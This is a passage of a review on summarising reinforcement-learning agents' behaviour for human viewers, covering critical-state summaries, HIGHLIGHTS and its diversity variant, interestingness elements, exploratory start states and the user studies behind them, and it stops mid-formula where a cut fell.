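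Huang and colleagues' first study, also from 2018, used Pong and 72 participants. They built the sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error in each, so that they could measure the effect of each error separately. One set was correct, one contained a wrong action, one lacked a critical state, and two contained a false positive, one milder than the other. A sixth group saw no states and read only that the policy wins in 95% of cases.

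Before seeing any of this, participants judged six scenes from the game and agreed that two were critical. In both, the ball had almost reached the policy's paddle. Afterwards they rated the policy and said whether they would take control of it in each of the six scenes.

People who saw a set with a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each). Sets with missing or false-positive critical states did not clearly change these ratings. People who saw those sets took control somewhat more often in the two critical scenes, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

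Huang and colleagues suggest that because Pong is so simple, people who see the policy return one difficult ball assume it can return others. The study was also small. An even split would put 12 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.2 standard deviations. A missing critical state could therefore have had a moderate effect on trust that the study didn't detect.

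Almost half the participants who saw a correct set still took control unnecessarily in a critical scene, even though they had watched the policy choose the right action in a similar one. This group tended to intervene less than the people who had read only the winning rate, but the difference was a trend and not a firm result. Caution may explain some of the unnecessary interventions, because participants faced no penalty for taking control in the questionnaire.

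### Two driving policies with similar crash rates

For their second study, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. They trained policy A for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. Policy A crashed once per 700 time steps on average, and policy B once per 640. That is about 14 and 16 crashes per 10,000 steps, so crash rates alone give little reason to prefer either policy. But policy B failed in a few simple traffic situations that policy A had learned to handle.

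Each of the 60 participants judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states per policy, another saw each policy act in random states, and a third watched a one-minute rollout of each. To choose the critical states, Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 steps, sorted the 1,000 most critical states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. Policy A's critical states all looked reasonable, while policy B's included two false positives and mostly came from simpler driving situations.

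Participants then looked at nine traffic scenes, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control. The critical-state group was significantly more inclined to take over from policy B than from policy A (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not distinguish between the policies in this way. An interaction test, which checks whether the gap between the policies depended on what people had seen, gave p = 0.005. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern, but the same test gave only p = 0.1.

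These two results may differ partly because there were more takeover ratings, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Each person gave 14 takeover ratings, one for each critical scene and policy, but only one trust rating per policy. However, the takeover test has 777 degrees of freedom, so it counts almost every rating as separate evidence. If someone disliked policy B overall, her seven ratings of it add little more evidence than one would, so the p-value of 0.005 is probably too low.

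The study also compared only two policies, so it can't establish how often critical states reveal a weaker one. Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but treats the wrong states as critical. They suspect that nobody should trust it, because it will probably fail in some situations outside its training. Policy B fits this suspicion, since it had a similar crash rate to policy A but had odd critical states and failed in simple traffic. However, this is only one example, and the researchers chose its test scenes.

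### When should a viewer take over?

Huang and colleagues also argue that critical states should help a person supervise a policy. Suppose a passenger has seen a car's critical states, found nothing obviously wrong and decided to ride in it. Any situation on the road then falls into one of three cases.

| Does the passenger think the state is critical? | Does the policy treat it as critical? | What she should do |
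|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the car in control, because she does not mind which action it takes |
| Yes | Yes | Leave the car in control, because she has seen and approved what it does |
| Yes | No | Take over immediately |

Without the summary, she could not tell the second case from the third. When a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk, she knows that the car must stop, but not whether it has learned to. She may grab the wheel when there is no need, or wait until it is too late.

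The argument works if the passenger is an expert at the task, as Huang and colleagues assume explicitly. In the first case, she leaves the car alone because she sees no danger, which is a mistake if there is a danger she doesn't recognise. A passenger who has never driven on black ice may think an ordinary-looking bend is routine. Critical states can help her there only if the car recognises the danger and the summary includes that moment. Huang and colleagues expect people supervising cars or factory robots to know enough, but accept that this may not hold for more complex tasks.

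The third case is harder because the passenger also has to notice what the summary leaves out. In the driving study, the ten states shown represented 1,000, so a type of situation could be missing only because another state in its cluster was more critical. She also has to decide how far each example generalises, such as whether a car that stops for a pedestrian on a crosswalk would stop for one who crosses elsewhere. Huang and colleagues use this example and expect an attentive passenger to be ready to take over. The Pong study gives little evidence that people can make these judgements reliably, even though its sets were small enough that a missing state should have been easy to notice.

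The second case depends on a similar generalisation. The passenger has approved the car's action in a few scenes and must trust it in every similar scene. A learned policy can brake for a pedestrian at noon and fail to at dusk. Almost half of the Pong participants took control after seeing a correct set, perhaps because they were unwilling to generalise that far. That reluctance is wrong according to the argument, but it is not obviously unreasonable.

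Treating "critical to the policy" as a sign of competence causes two further problems. First, a policy can reliably choose the right action in a state it does not consider critical, and the passenger will then take over unnecessarily. Second, false positives cause a problem that the table does not show. If the car brakes hard for an empty crosswalk, the passenger sees nothing critical and leaves it in control, but the driver behind may hit it. Huang and colleagues want people to catch false positives before they agree to ride, but the Pong study found no clear sign that false positives put people off.

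The argument does deal well with one weakness of critical-state methods: they can miss states where the agent fails whatever it does, such as the icy bend. A passenger who knows that ice is dangerous and notices that none of the clips include ice would correctly take over. But she would have to do so early enough to make a difference, which neither study tested, because participants judged still scenes in a questionnaire instead of intervening in a moving car.

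### More trust in both policies

People who saw critical states in the driving study were better at telling the good policy from the bad one, but they also trusted both policies more. Across the seven critical scenes, they were less inclined to take over from either policy than people who had seen random states or a rollout. Takeover ratings differed significantly overall depending on what people had seen (p = 0.006). Huang and colleagues regard the extra trust as a benefit too.

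Whether fewer interventions are a benefit depends on which ones people gave up. If a car will fail in two of seven scenes, one passenger might take over in exactly those two, and another in two of the five that the car can handle. The first is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her trust matches what the car can do, while the second makes two needless interventions and misses both failures. An average over all seven scenes would not distinguish between them, because they intervene equally often.

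The increase in trust was probably somewhat beneficial for policy A, since the Pong results suggest that people intervene too much by default. It is more worrying for policy B, which fails in at least two of the seven scenes, because being less willing to take over in those scenes is overtrust. Huang and colleagues pooled the seven scenes in their statistical tests, so the results don't show whether critical states made people more or less cautious in the two where caution was needed. People were more willing to take over from policy B than from policy A, but they could still have been too reluctant with both.

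Another reason to expect overtrust is that hopeless situations get low scores, so a set of critical states can contain many narrow escapes and few failures. A viewer may conclude from such a set that the car copes with danger in general.

An experiment can check for overtrust by looking separately at people's choices in cases where the agent deserves less trust. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected an agent in a small grid game and then decided whether to accept the updated version. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse. One group watched the old and new versions play on the board where they had given their corrections, and another group watched them play on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, the first group made the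 right choice 42.0% of the time and the second group 72.7%. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations.

Solomon and colleagues' result shows that well-chosen examples can make people trust an agent less when they should, which Huang and colleagues could not establish from their pooled ratings. But Solomon and colleagues chose their examples by the contrast between two policies, so their result does not show that critical states prevent overtrust.

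### Has anyone repeated the takeover result?

There seems to be no direct replication of either of Huang and colleagues' studies. In *Explaining robot policies*, Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) repeat the claim that critical states help people understand a policy faster, but several of them also worked on the original studies. They also limit the claim. When a robot is used in conditions that differ from those in training, they recommend showing states that it does not normally visit. Frost and colleagues likewise expected critical states to be uninformative in that situation.

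The closest later test, *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025), used a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway and badly in the leftmost one. After watching five episodes, 160 participants saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Each summary's score measured how well a computer model could learn to predict the car's actions from it. Participants who had seen a high-scoring summary did better than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). The study supports choosing examples carefully before asking people to supervise an agent, but it does not show whether critical states are the right examples.

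In a pilot for the same study, participants watched a summary of one car and then tried to pick it out among cars with different policies. If the summary contained collisions, they tended to choose a car that collided, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. This could be a particular problem for critical states, because a rule that favours dangerous moments may show more collisions when the agent handles danger badly. Viewers may then remember the crashes and overlook how the car drives the rest of the time.

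## What is gained by showing varied moments as well as important ones?

A viewer who has watched Pac-Man narrowly escape a ghost learns little from four more similar escapes. Amir and Amir expected HIGHLIGHTS to produce repetitive summaries like this when the most important situations resemble each other. For a self-driving car, the five highest-scoring moments might all be ones in which a vehicle ahead brakes sharply. The summary would then show only emergency stops, and the viewer would never see the car merge or encounter a pedestrian.

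### Comparing a new state with the most similar one

Amir and Amir wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to avoid this. It changes one step of the algorithm. Once the summary is full, HIGHLIGHTS compares each new state with the least important state in the summary, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it with the most similar one. If the new state is more important, its clip replaces the similar state's clip; otherwise, the program discards the new state. A fairly unimportant state can therefore stay in the summary as long as no similar, more important state turns up.

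Suppose the budget is two clips and each state is a point on a line. The summary contains a state at position 0 with importance 9 and a state at position 10 with importance 3. The agent then reaches a state at position 1 with importance 8. HIGHLIGHTS compares the new state with the least important one in the summary and replaces the state at position 10, so both clips come from almost the same place. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state with the nearest one, at position 0, and rejects it because 8 is less than 9. The summary therefore keeps its clips from positions 0 and 10.

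Now suppose that the summary starts with two similar states, one at position 0 with importance 5 and one at position 1 with importance 6. The agent then reaches a state at position 10 with importance 4. HIGHLIGHTS rejects it because 4 is less than 5, the lowest importance in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it with the most similar state, the one at position 1, and rejects it because 4 is less than 6, even though the two states are nine units apart. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can preserve variety that a summary already has, but it has no step designed to increase it.

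The result also depends on the order in which the agent visits the states. If it had visited positions 0 and 10 first, they would have filled the summary, and position 1 would then have replaced position 0. The final summary would have been varied instead of repetitive. HIGHLIGHTS would have kept positions 0 and 1 in either order because they have the two highest scores.

A summary can also lose variety it already has, because the state in it that is most similar to a new one may still be very different. If the summary contains position 0 (importance 5) and position 10 (importance 3), a state at position 6 with importance 4 replaces the one at position 10. A state at position 4 with importance 5 then replaces the one at position 6. A few more replacements like these could leave both states in the summary close to position 0.

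Huber and colleagues give a slightly different description of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, in which a state is added only if it differs enough from those already chosen. With a recording of the whole run, a program can apply this rule from the most important state downwards. In the second example, it would take position 1, skip position 0 as too similar, and take position 10. This version does select for variety, and the order in which states are encountered has no effect, but someone has to decide how much difference is enough. Studies that report results for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV may therefore have tested different rules.

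### Clustering and spreading clips apart

Huang and colleagues sort critical states into ten groups and show the most critical state from each. Their grouping method, k-means++, starts with ten centres that are usually far apart. It assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

Clustering can find variety that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would miss. With the three states from the second example and two clusters, positions 0 and 1 form one cluster and position 10 the other, so viewers see positions 1 and 10. But the method makes ten clusters whether the car faces three kinds of critical situation or thirty. A cluster of five states gets as many clips as a cluster of 500, so viewers can't tell which situations are common. The most critical states of two neighbouring clusters may also both lie near the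 boundary between them, so the summary can still contain two similar states.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, spread clips apart more directly. When their program has *k* clips and finds another candidate, it drops whichever clip leaves the highest value of

max d(s_i, s_j) × min d(s_i, s_j),

where *d* is the distance between two states, and the maximum and minimum are over all pairs of clips that remain. Sequeira and Gervasio describe this as maximising total diversity, but the formula is not a sum of distances, and a sum would work badly. Four clips at positions 0, 0, 10 and 10 have distances that add up to 40, while clips at 0, 3, 7 and 10 have distances that add up to only 34. A sum would therefore prefer two pairs of duplicates. The product is 0 for the duplicates and 30 for the clips that are spread out.

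This formula does not use importance, which affects only the choice of candidates. The table shows which states from the second example each rule keeps if the agent reaches position 0 (importance 5), position 1 (importance 6) and position 10 (importance 4) in that order.

| Rule | Positions kept | Total importance | Distance between the clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | 0 and 1 | 11 | 1 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 0 and 1 | 11 | 1 |
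| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a minimum difference | 1 and 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Most important state from each of two clusters | 1 and 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Largest distance times smallest distance | 0 and 10 | 9 | 10 |

### What counts as different

Real states, unlike positions on a line, have no obvious distance between them. Amir and Amir suggest Euclidean distance if each state is a list of features, but this distance depends heavily on the units. A car's speed in kilometres per hour can vary by more than 100 while its lane number varies by 2, so speed will determine almost all of the distance unless someone rescales the features.

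Septon and colleagues used the Euclidean distance in a version of Pac-Man where the agent's input is the screen image. Clearing half the maze of pellets changes many pixels, but a ghost moving one step closer to Pac-Man changes only a few. With a distance between images, the same chase at two stages of the game could therefore count as varied, while a safe moment and a deadly one could count as duplicates.

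Huang and colleagues clustered states by the output of the network's last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its final output. States that call for similar decisions will often have similar numbers there, even if they look different on screen. But states that the agent never learned to tell apart may also be grouped together. If a car's network responds the same way to red and green lights, scenes with either colour may fall into one cluster, and the summary would then show only one of the colours.

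Sequeira and Gervasio measured how different two moments were by the difference in game score, so that clips would come from different stages of the game. They mention visual difference and distance in time as alternatives. None of these measures guarantees different behaviour, since an agent can do the same thing early and late in a game.

A distance measure can also compare whole trajectories, as Amir and Amir proposed for future work. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) scores each new example by how much its length, starting time and starting state differ from those of earlier examples. It adds a bonus if the example leads to a better outcome than the original when most earlier examples led to a worse one, or vice versa. With this bonus, viewers see both improvements and failures, which a distance between states may not achieve.

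None of the user studies by Amir and Amir, Huang and colleagues, Septon and colleagues, and Sequeira and Gervasio compared different distance measures, so the choice of measure still depends on what seems plausible for the task.

### Testing the diversity rule

In their second experiment, also from 2018, Amir and Amir asked 48 participants to choose between the same three Pac-Man agents, using summaries from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, HIGHLIGHTS and random selection. The hardest choice was between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, whose average scores were only 470 points apart. Here participants were more likely to choose the better agent with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS (odds ratio 4.2, p = 0.007). For example, if participants chose correctly half the time with HIGHLIGHTS, this ratio would mean they did so 81% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The difference between the two methods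 was not significant for the other two pairs of agents.

Plain HIGHLIGHTS did worse on the hardest pair than it had in the first experiment, which made HIGHLIGHTS-DIV look better. Amir and Amir point out that every participant used both methods, so inattentive participants should have done badly with both. The difference between the methods also remained significant when they combined the HIGHLIGHTS results from the two experiments.

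Participants' comments suggest why the varied clips helped. Many mentioned that a ghost caught the weaker agent in one clip, or that the better agent ate ghosts. The experiment had a reasonable number of viewers, but it appears to have used only one summary per agent from each version of HIGHLIGHTS. The result may therefore depend on whether HIGHLIGHTS-DIV happened to include that one death, and clips from another set of games might have given a different result.

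Varied clips also made people more confident, even where accuracy did not clearly improve. On the easiest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games, participants were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS (odds ratio 2.82) but not significantly more accurate. When they compared the two methods' summaries of the same agent, they leaned towards HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for the 400-game agent (p = 0.1) and had no preference for the 2,000-game agent.

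Later researchers have mostly used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as a component of other explanations. Saulières describes studies that combine it with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a decision, and with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward. These studies, by Huber and colleagues and by Septon and colleagues, don't show what the diversity rule adds, because neither compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with plain HIGHLIGHTS in the same game. Huang and colleagues also had no group that saw critical states without clustering. The direct evidence for adding diversity to importance is therefore one result, for two similar agents in one game.

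### Other reasons to show a moment

Choosing clips for different reasons can also make a summary more varied. Sequeira and Gervasio call these reasons interestingness elements and compute them from records of the agent's experience, including how often it visited each state, what it did there, what happened next and how much reward it expected.

The simplest element is frequency. A program counts how often the agent visits each state and picks the most and least visited. Frequent states show the agent's typical behaviour. Infrequent states may be ones it barely explored or ones so harmful that it learned to avoid them. Even these are states the agent reached during its own training or testing, whereas Frost and colleagues get variety by starting the agent in new places.

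The second element is how certain the agent is about what to do. Sequeira and Gervasio measure uncertainty by how evenly the agent has spread its choices among *N* actions:

ξ(s) = −Σ_a p(a|s) ln p(a|s) / ln N,

where p(a|s) is the share of visits to state *s* on which the agent took action *a*. With four actions, ξ is 1 if the agent took each of them 25 times in 100 visits, and about 0.12 if it took one of them 97 times and the others once each. This is the entropy from the critical-state method of Huang and colleagues, divided by its maximum, but it comes from the agent's history instead of its final policy. It can therefore pick out situations that were hard to learn. Huang and colleagues look only for low entropy, while Sequeira and Gervasio also show high-entropy states, because the agent may need help or more training there. However, entropy can also be high because the choice makes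 no difference.

The third element is states whose value is a local minimum or maximum. The value of a state, V(s), is the highest Q-value available there. A state is a local minimum if the agent has never moved directly from it to a state of lower value, and a local maximum if it has never moved directly to one of higher value. For example, a state worth 40 that has led only to states worth 55 and 70 is a minimum. Maxima tend to show the agent succeeding, and minima tend to show it in trouble. Minima may include states where every action is about equally bad, which a critical-state method would rank low.

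The fourth element is a sequence that starts at a minimum and ends at a maximum. The program builds a graph of all the states the agent has visited and the probabilities of moving between them, then searches for a likely path to a high-value state. The clip shows how the agent gets from a difficult situation to one it has learned to prefer.

### Which moments conveyed strengths and limitations?

Sequeira and Gervasio tested these elements with Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps across a river on logs to reach a lily pad. They trained three agents, two of them with deliberate faults. The *optimized* agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The *high-vision* agent saw cars from much further away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. It reached level 2.0. The *fear-water* agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, compared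 with 200 for the others, so it would not jump onto the logs and never got past level 1.

The study compared eleven types of summary. Six each showed four clips of a single kind, such as maxima or infrequent states. Three each combined two clips from each end of a scale, such as two maxima and two minima. One showed six clips, one of each kind, and the last showed a single sequence from a minimum to a maximum. Each clip except the sequence lasted about five seconds.

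Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of 77. Each person saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, always with the three agents side by side. Participants marked the parts of the game where each agent spent most of its time and where it needed practice, then rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

To see whether people judged the agents correctly relative to each other, Sequeira and Gervasio compared the pattern of average ratings with the levels the agents reached and the lives they lost. The table shows the difference on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1.

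| Clips shown | Error on who can reach advanced levels | Error on who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain states | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain states | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
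| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People shown clips of frequent states could judge almost perfectly which agent would get furthest, but were worst at judging which needed help. The opposite was true for infrequent states. A summary with two clips of each kind did well on both questions, with the same total of four clips.

Minima were good at revealing the high-vision agent's limitations. When people marked where this agent needed practice, their error was 0.08 with minima, 0.47 with maxima and 0.63 with certain states. Combining maxima and minima reduced it to 0.03. But the combination misled people about the optimized agent, for which the error was 0.47, compared with 0.01 with maxima alone. People also underestimated the optimized agent's overall ability when they saw only minima or only uncertain states. A developer who doesn't yet know whether an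 agent is good can't tell which of these errors to expect.

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single kind of summary was enough for every agent and every question. More variety was not always better. The summary with one clip of each kind was allowed the most clips, yet people judged the agents poorly with it and were least confident in their answers. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mixture confused people, and that the clips of infrequent and uncertain moments made the agents look worse than they were. People were most confident with the single sequence, which also gave a fairly accurate picture of how the agents compared.

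The results for the fear-water agent are harder to interpret. Whichever kind of summary people saw, they did badly at marking where this agent needed practice, with errors from 0.44 to 0.80. Sequeira and Gervasio based the correct answer on how often the agent died in each part of the game, and this agent never died in the river. They also say its greatest difficulty was jumping onto the logs, so someone who noticed this and marked the river would have increased the error.

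Sequeira and Gervasio found that the kind of summary changed people's answers, but they didn't test whether one kind was significantly more accurate than another. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, though a gap as wide as 0.00 to 0.92 probably isn't. None of the eleven summaries used the importance score from HIGHLIGHTS, so we can't tell from this study whether these elements work better than that score or add anything to it.

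Later work used interestingness to measure how similar whole games are. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) clustered the games of an agent that commands military units. The two main clusters separated games by the type of unit the agent started with, although the clustering used only the interestingness scores. *IxDRL* (2023) did the same for Breakout, a game of breaking bricks with a ball, after averaging each score over a whole game, which can hide a single bad moment in a long game. The number of clusters was again a matter of judgement. The best statistical fit had 14 clusters, but the paper presented 5 because that gave a better balance between the number of clusters and their sizes.

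## Which start states reveal how an agent behaves in unfamiliar situations?

A selection rule can find a rare moment only if it was recorded. In the four-room grid of Frost and colleagues, no rule can show how the agent behaves in the top-right room, because the agent has never been there. Recording more runs helps only if the agent sometimes enters that room. If it does so once in 10,000 runs, a thousand recordings have about a 10% chance of including a visit.

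### Agents that fail after a small change

This gap would matter little if agents behaved much the same in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player scores by travelling along every line on a board while avoiding five enemies.

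Witty and colleagues divide states into three sets. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states, such as those in the top-right room of the grid, are ones that some other policy could reach but this agent doesn't. Unreachable states are ones that no policy could reach from the usual start, although the rules of the game still apply in them.

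Researchers put the agent in off-policy states by making it take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game, or by having it take over a game that a person or another agent had begun. For unreachable states, they wrote their own version of Amidar and altered the board before play started. They removed enemies, moved one enemy along its track, added a line, marked up to four of the 88 lines as already travelled, or moved the player.

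The agent coped badly, especially when the player started somewhere new or some lines were already filled in. It mostly stood still and often lost the game without completing any lines. In one example, filling in one line cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this left it with less to do. Agents trained on the altered games scored 77% of the normal reward with lines filled in and 90% with a moved player, so these games were not too hard to learn.

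The agent also overestimated how much reward it would get from off-policy and unreachable states. Its Q-values may therefore be least accurate in the states a developer most needs to see, which makes them a risky way to rank unfamiliar states.

How well an agent copes with unfamiliar start states depends partly on its training. An agent that took 50 random actions at the start of each training game earned almost twice as much reward on the altered boards as one that didn't. Developers can't tell from ordinary rollouts whether an agent has learned to handle unfamiliar start states, so they have to run it from such states.

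### Steering the agent somewhere new

Frost and colleagues use a second policy, the exploration policy, to move the agent before the clip begins:

1. Start the agent in its training environment and let it act. Pause at a randomly chosen point.
2. Give control to the exploration policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. Return control to the agent for the rest of the rollout.
4. Show viewers what the agent does from that point on.

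They call the new starting points counterfactual states because each clip shows what the agent would do if it had gone there instead. The term also has another meaning in this field. In *RACCER* (2023), a counterfactual state is one in which the agent would choose a different action from the one it just took, and viewers see it beside the original state. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) also pairs original states, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with counterfactual ones. These pairs help explain single decisions, and neither state has to be far from the agent's usual path.

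The aim of the method of Frost and colleagues is to show rollouts like those the agent will produce in use. The probability of a rollout τ is

p(τ) = p₀(s₀) ∏_t π(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t),

where p₀(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀, π is the agent's policy, and the last term is the probability that the environment moves to each next state. The policy stays the same after training. If the environment also responds to actions as it did before, only p₀ can differ. An exploration policy that reproduces the start states the agent will meet in use therefore reproduces the rollouts too.

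When a developer can't predict which unfamiliar states an agent will start in, Frost and colleagues spread the start states evenly over all reachable states. If she expects only small changes, they spread them over the states within some distance of those seen in training.

An even spread works well in a small environment. With four rooms of equal size, ten random starts have about a 6% chance of missing any particular room. But if an agent fails in 1% of its reachable states, ten random starts will miss all of those failures about 90% of the time. In a large environment, ten clips can't represent all the reachable states, so the developer needs either a better guess about which states matter or a rule for picking the most informative rollouts.

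A simulator can often place an agent directly in any state without an exploration policy, but Frost and colleagues argue that it is hard to limit this to states the agent could reach. A random setting of a driving simulator might put two cars in the same space, or a car at full speed a metre from a wall with no room behind it to have accelerated. An exploration policy avoids this problem because it moves the agent by valid actions, which lead only to reachable states. It also suits physical robots better, since a test driver can steer a real car into many states that nobody could reset it to directly.

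The disadvantage is that somebody must supply an exploration policy. Frost and colleagues wrote theirs by hand so that their study would test the value of varied start states and not the quality of an exploration algorithm. Their policy picks a random cell that the agent could occupy and walks towards it, which is easy in a grid. For more complex environments, they suggest existing algorithms that train a policy to visit states evenly or to learn many distinct skills. The clips would then omit any region that the algorithm failed to reach.

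*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* uses a similar handover for a different purpose. Its algorithm, Deviate and Continue, leaves a recorded rollout by sampling a different action from the agent's own policy. After a set number of deviations, the policy continues as usual. The algorithm tries this from every state in the rollout and keeps the result with the highest quality score. Because the policy might have made these deviations anyway, they are likely to stay closer to its ordinary behaviour than a walk to a random cell would.

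*TalkToAgent* (2025) lets the user choose the deviation by asking a question, such as what would happen if a pump's voltage were 2.5. A language model turns the question into a temporary change of control, after which the original policy resumes. For some questions, the language model writes code for a whole substitute policy.

### Changes that exploratory starts can and can't cover

Frost and colleagues describe five kinds of distribution shift, or ways in which conditions in use can differ from those in training. They expect their method to help with three of them (A, C and E).

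| Shift | What is different in use | Do they expect exploratory starts to help? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent starts in a new state that it could have reached in training | Yes |
| B | The agent starts in a state that it could not have reached in training | Probably not |
| C | The surroundings change, but the agent's network represents them much as before | Yes |
| D | The environment responds differently to actions everywhere | Probably not |
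| E | The environment responds differently to actions in a few states | Yes, for what the agent does afterwards |

For a self-driving car, shift D might be a city where every road is icy. A clip recorded on dry roads would be misleading from the start, even if it began in the right place. Shift E might be one icy bend on an otherwise dry route. No clip from training can show the car sliding on the ice, but if the slide leaves the car at an angle in the next lane, a clip that starts from that position can show what the car does next.

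Shift C is the hardest to recognise in advance. Frost and colleagues give the example of a missing piece of wall in a corner, which makes no difference if the agent acts as though the wall were still there. People can easily misjudge this, because a change that looks trivial to them, such as one filled-in line in Amidar, may still affect the agent's behaviour.

Witty and colleagues compared the activations in the last layer of an agent's network with those from training, and found that the agent did worst in states where the activations were furthest from the training ones. A developer could make the same comparison in a changed environment, where a large distance would suggest that clips from the old environment are a poor guide to the agent's behavior.

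### What viewers learned from the new starts

Frost and colleagues tested only shift A in a 2021 workshop study. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each watched ten clips of an agent in the four-room grid and then answered ten questions. One group saw random rollouts, a second group, the critical-state baseline, saw rollouts containing the agent's lowest-entropy states, and a third saw rollouts from exploratory start states.

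The random and critical clips all came from runs that began in the top-left room, and none showed the agent in the room used for the first test. The study therefore tests whether it helps to see the relevant situation at all. It can't show that critical states are a bad way to choose clips, since a developer could combine the two methods.

In one task, participants watched the agent in the new room, where it usually failed, and then chose its true continuation from three videos. The two false continuations came from policies that Frost and colleagues wrote by hand, one that always succeeded and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the other task, new participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from various starts in all four rooms.

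| Clips shown | Chose the true continuation | People | Predicted success or failure correctly | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 10 | 63.2% | 19 |
| Critical | 14.6% | 10 | 64.1% | 17 |
| Exploratory | 36.4% | 10 | 69.0% | 21 |

The exploratory group was significantly better than the other two at choosing the continuation. But guessing would score 33.3%, and ten people answering ten questions each give only about 100 answers. The standard error of a score at chance level is then

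√(0.333 × 0.667 / 100) ≈ 0.047,

or nearly 5 percentage points. The exploratory group scored 3 points above chance, so its result can't be distinguished from guessing. Even this calculation is generous, because it treats all 100 answers as independent. Someone who misunderstands the agent will tend to get several questions wrong for the same reason.

A viewer who had learned only that the agent fails in the new room could have ruled out the successful video and guessed between the other two, scoring 50% on average. The exploratory group scored well below that, although it saw several clips of the agent in that room.

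The results for predicting success are no stronger. The 5.8-point difference between 63.2% and 69.0% has a standard error of about 5 points, and Frost and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the groups. A study would need roughly 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference this small.

Participants in this task might also have scored higher by ignoring the clips and always predicting failure. Frost and colleagues used two agents, one that could succeed only from the top-left room and one that could succeed only from the bottom-right. If they divided the questions evenly between the rooms, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time, and all three groups scored lower than that.

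### Scores below chance

People who know nothing about an agent should choose its true continuation about a third of the time, but the random group did so only 4% of the time, so most of its members probably shared a false belief. In the clips they saw, the agent usually reached its goal, and one of the false continuations also showed it succeeding in the new room. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Anyone who reasoned this way would have chosen the successful video and been wrong every time.

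This explanation is plausible, but Frost and colleagues don't report which of the false videos people chose. They also didn't test a group that saw no clips. Some participants may have expected a trained agent to succeed before they watched anything, in which case the clips only failed to correct that expectation.

The same assumption would lower scores less in the other task. One agent succeeded only from the top-left room. Viewers who generalised from clips recorded there would expect it to succeed everywhere and be right about one room in four. They would see the other agent fail, expect it to fail everywhere and be right about three rooms in four. Their average score across the two agents would be 50%, so nobody's score had to fall as sharply as it did with the continuations.

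The gap between 4% and 36.4% could therefore mean that exploratory starts removed a false belief without teaching people what the agent does. This is still useful, though much less so than being able to predict the agent. A developer who wrongly believes an agent can handle a new room may deploy it there, while one who is unsure has a reason to test it first.

Watkins and colleagues make a stronger claim in the abstract of their journal article, published later in 2021, calling exploratory states "more effective" under distribution shift but giving no figures. All seven people who wrote the workshop paper are among the article's ten authors, and the claim counts as a second confirmation only if it rests on a separate experiment.

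The obvious next test would use a learned exploration policy in an environment too complex for a handwritten policy. Any such test run with viewers since 2023 has attracted little notice. Frost and colleagues also wanted to test developers, who have more time than Mechanical Turk workers and know more about how agents tend to behave.

### Generating states and searching for them

A program can generate an image of a new state instead of moving the agent to one. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) trained a neural network to turn a code of 100 numbers into an image that looks like the agent's game. They trained it on 10,000 frames from the agent's play, with some random actions mixed in, and gave extra weight to the parts of each image that affected the agent's decisions. Without this weighting, the network tended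 to leave out small but vital details such as the ball in Pong.

The program then searches for a code that minimises

E(x) = T(π(g(x, z))) + αR(x),

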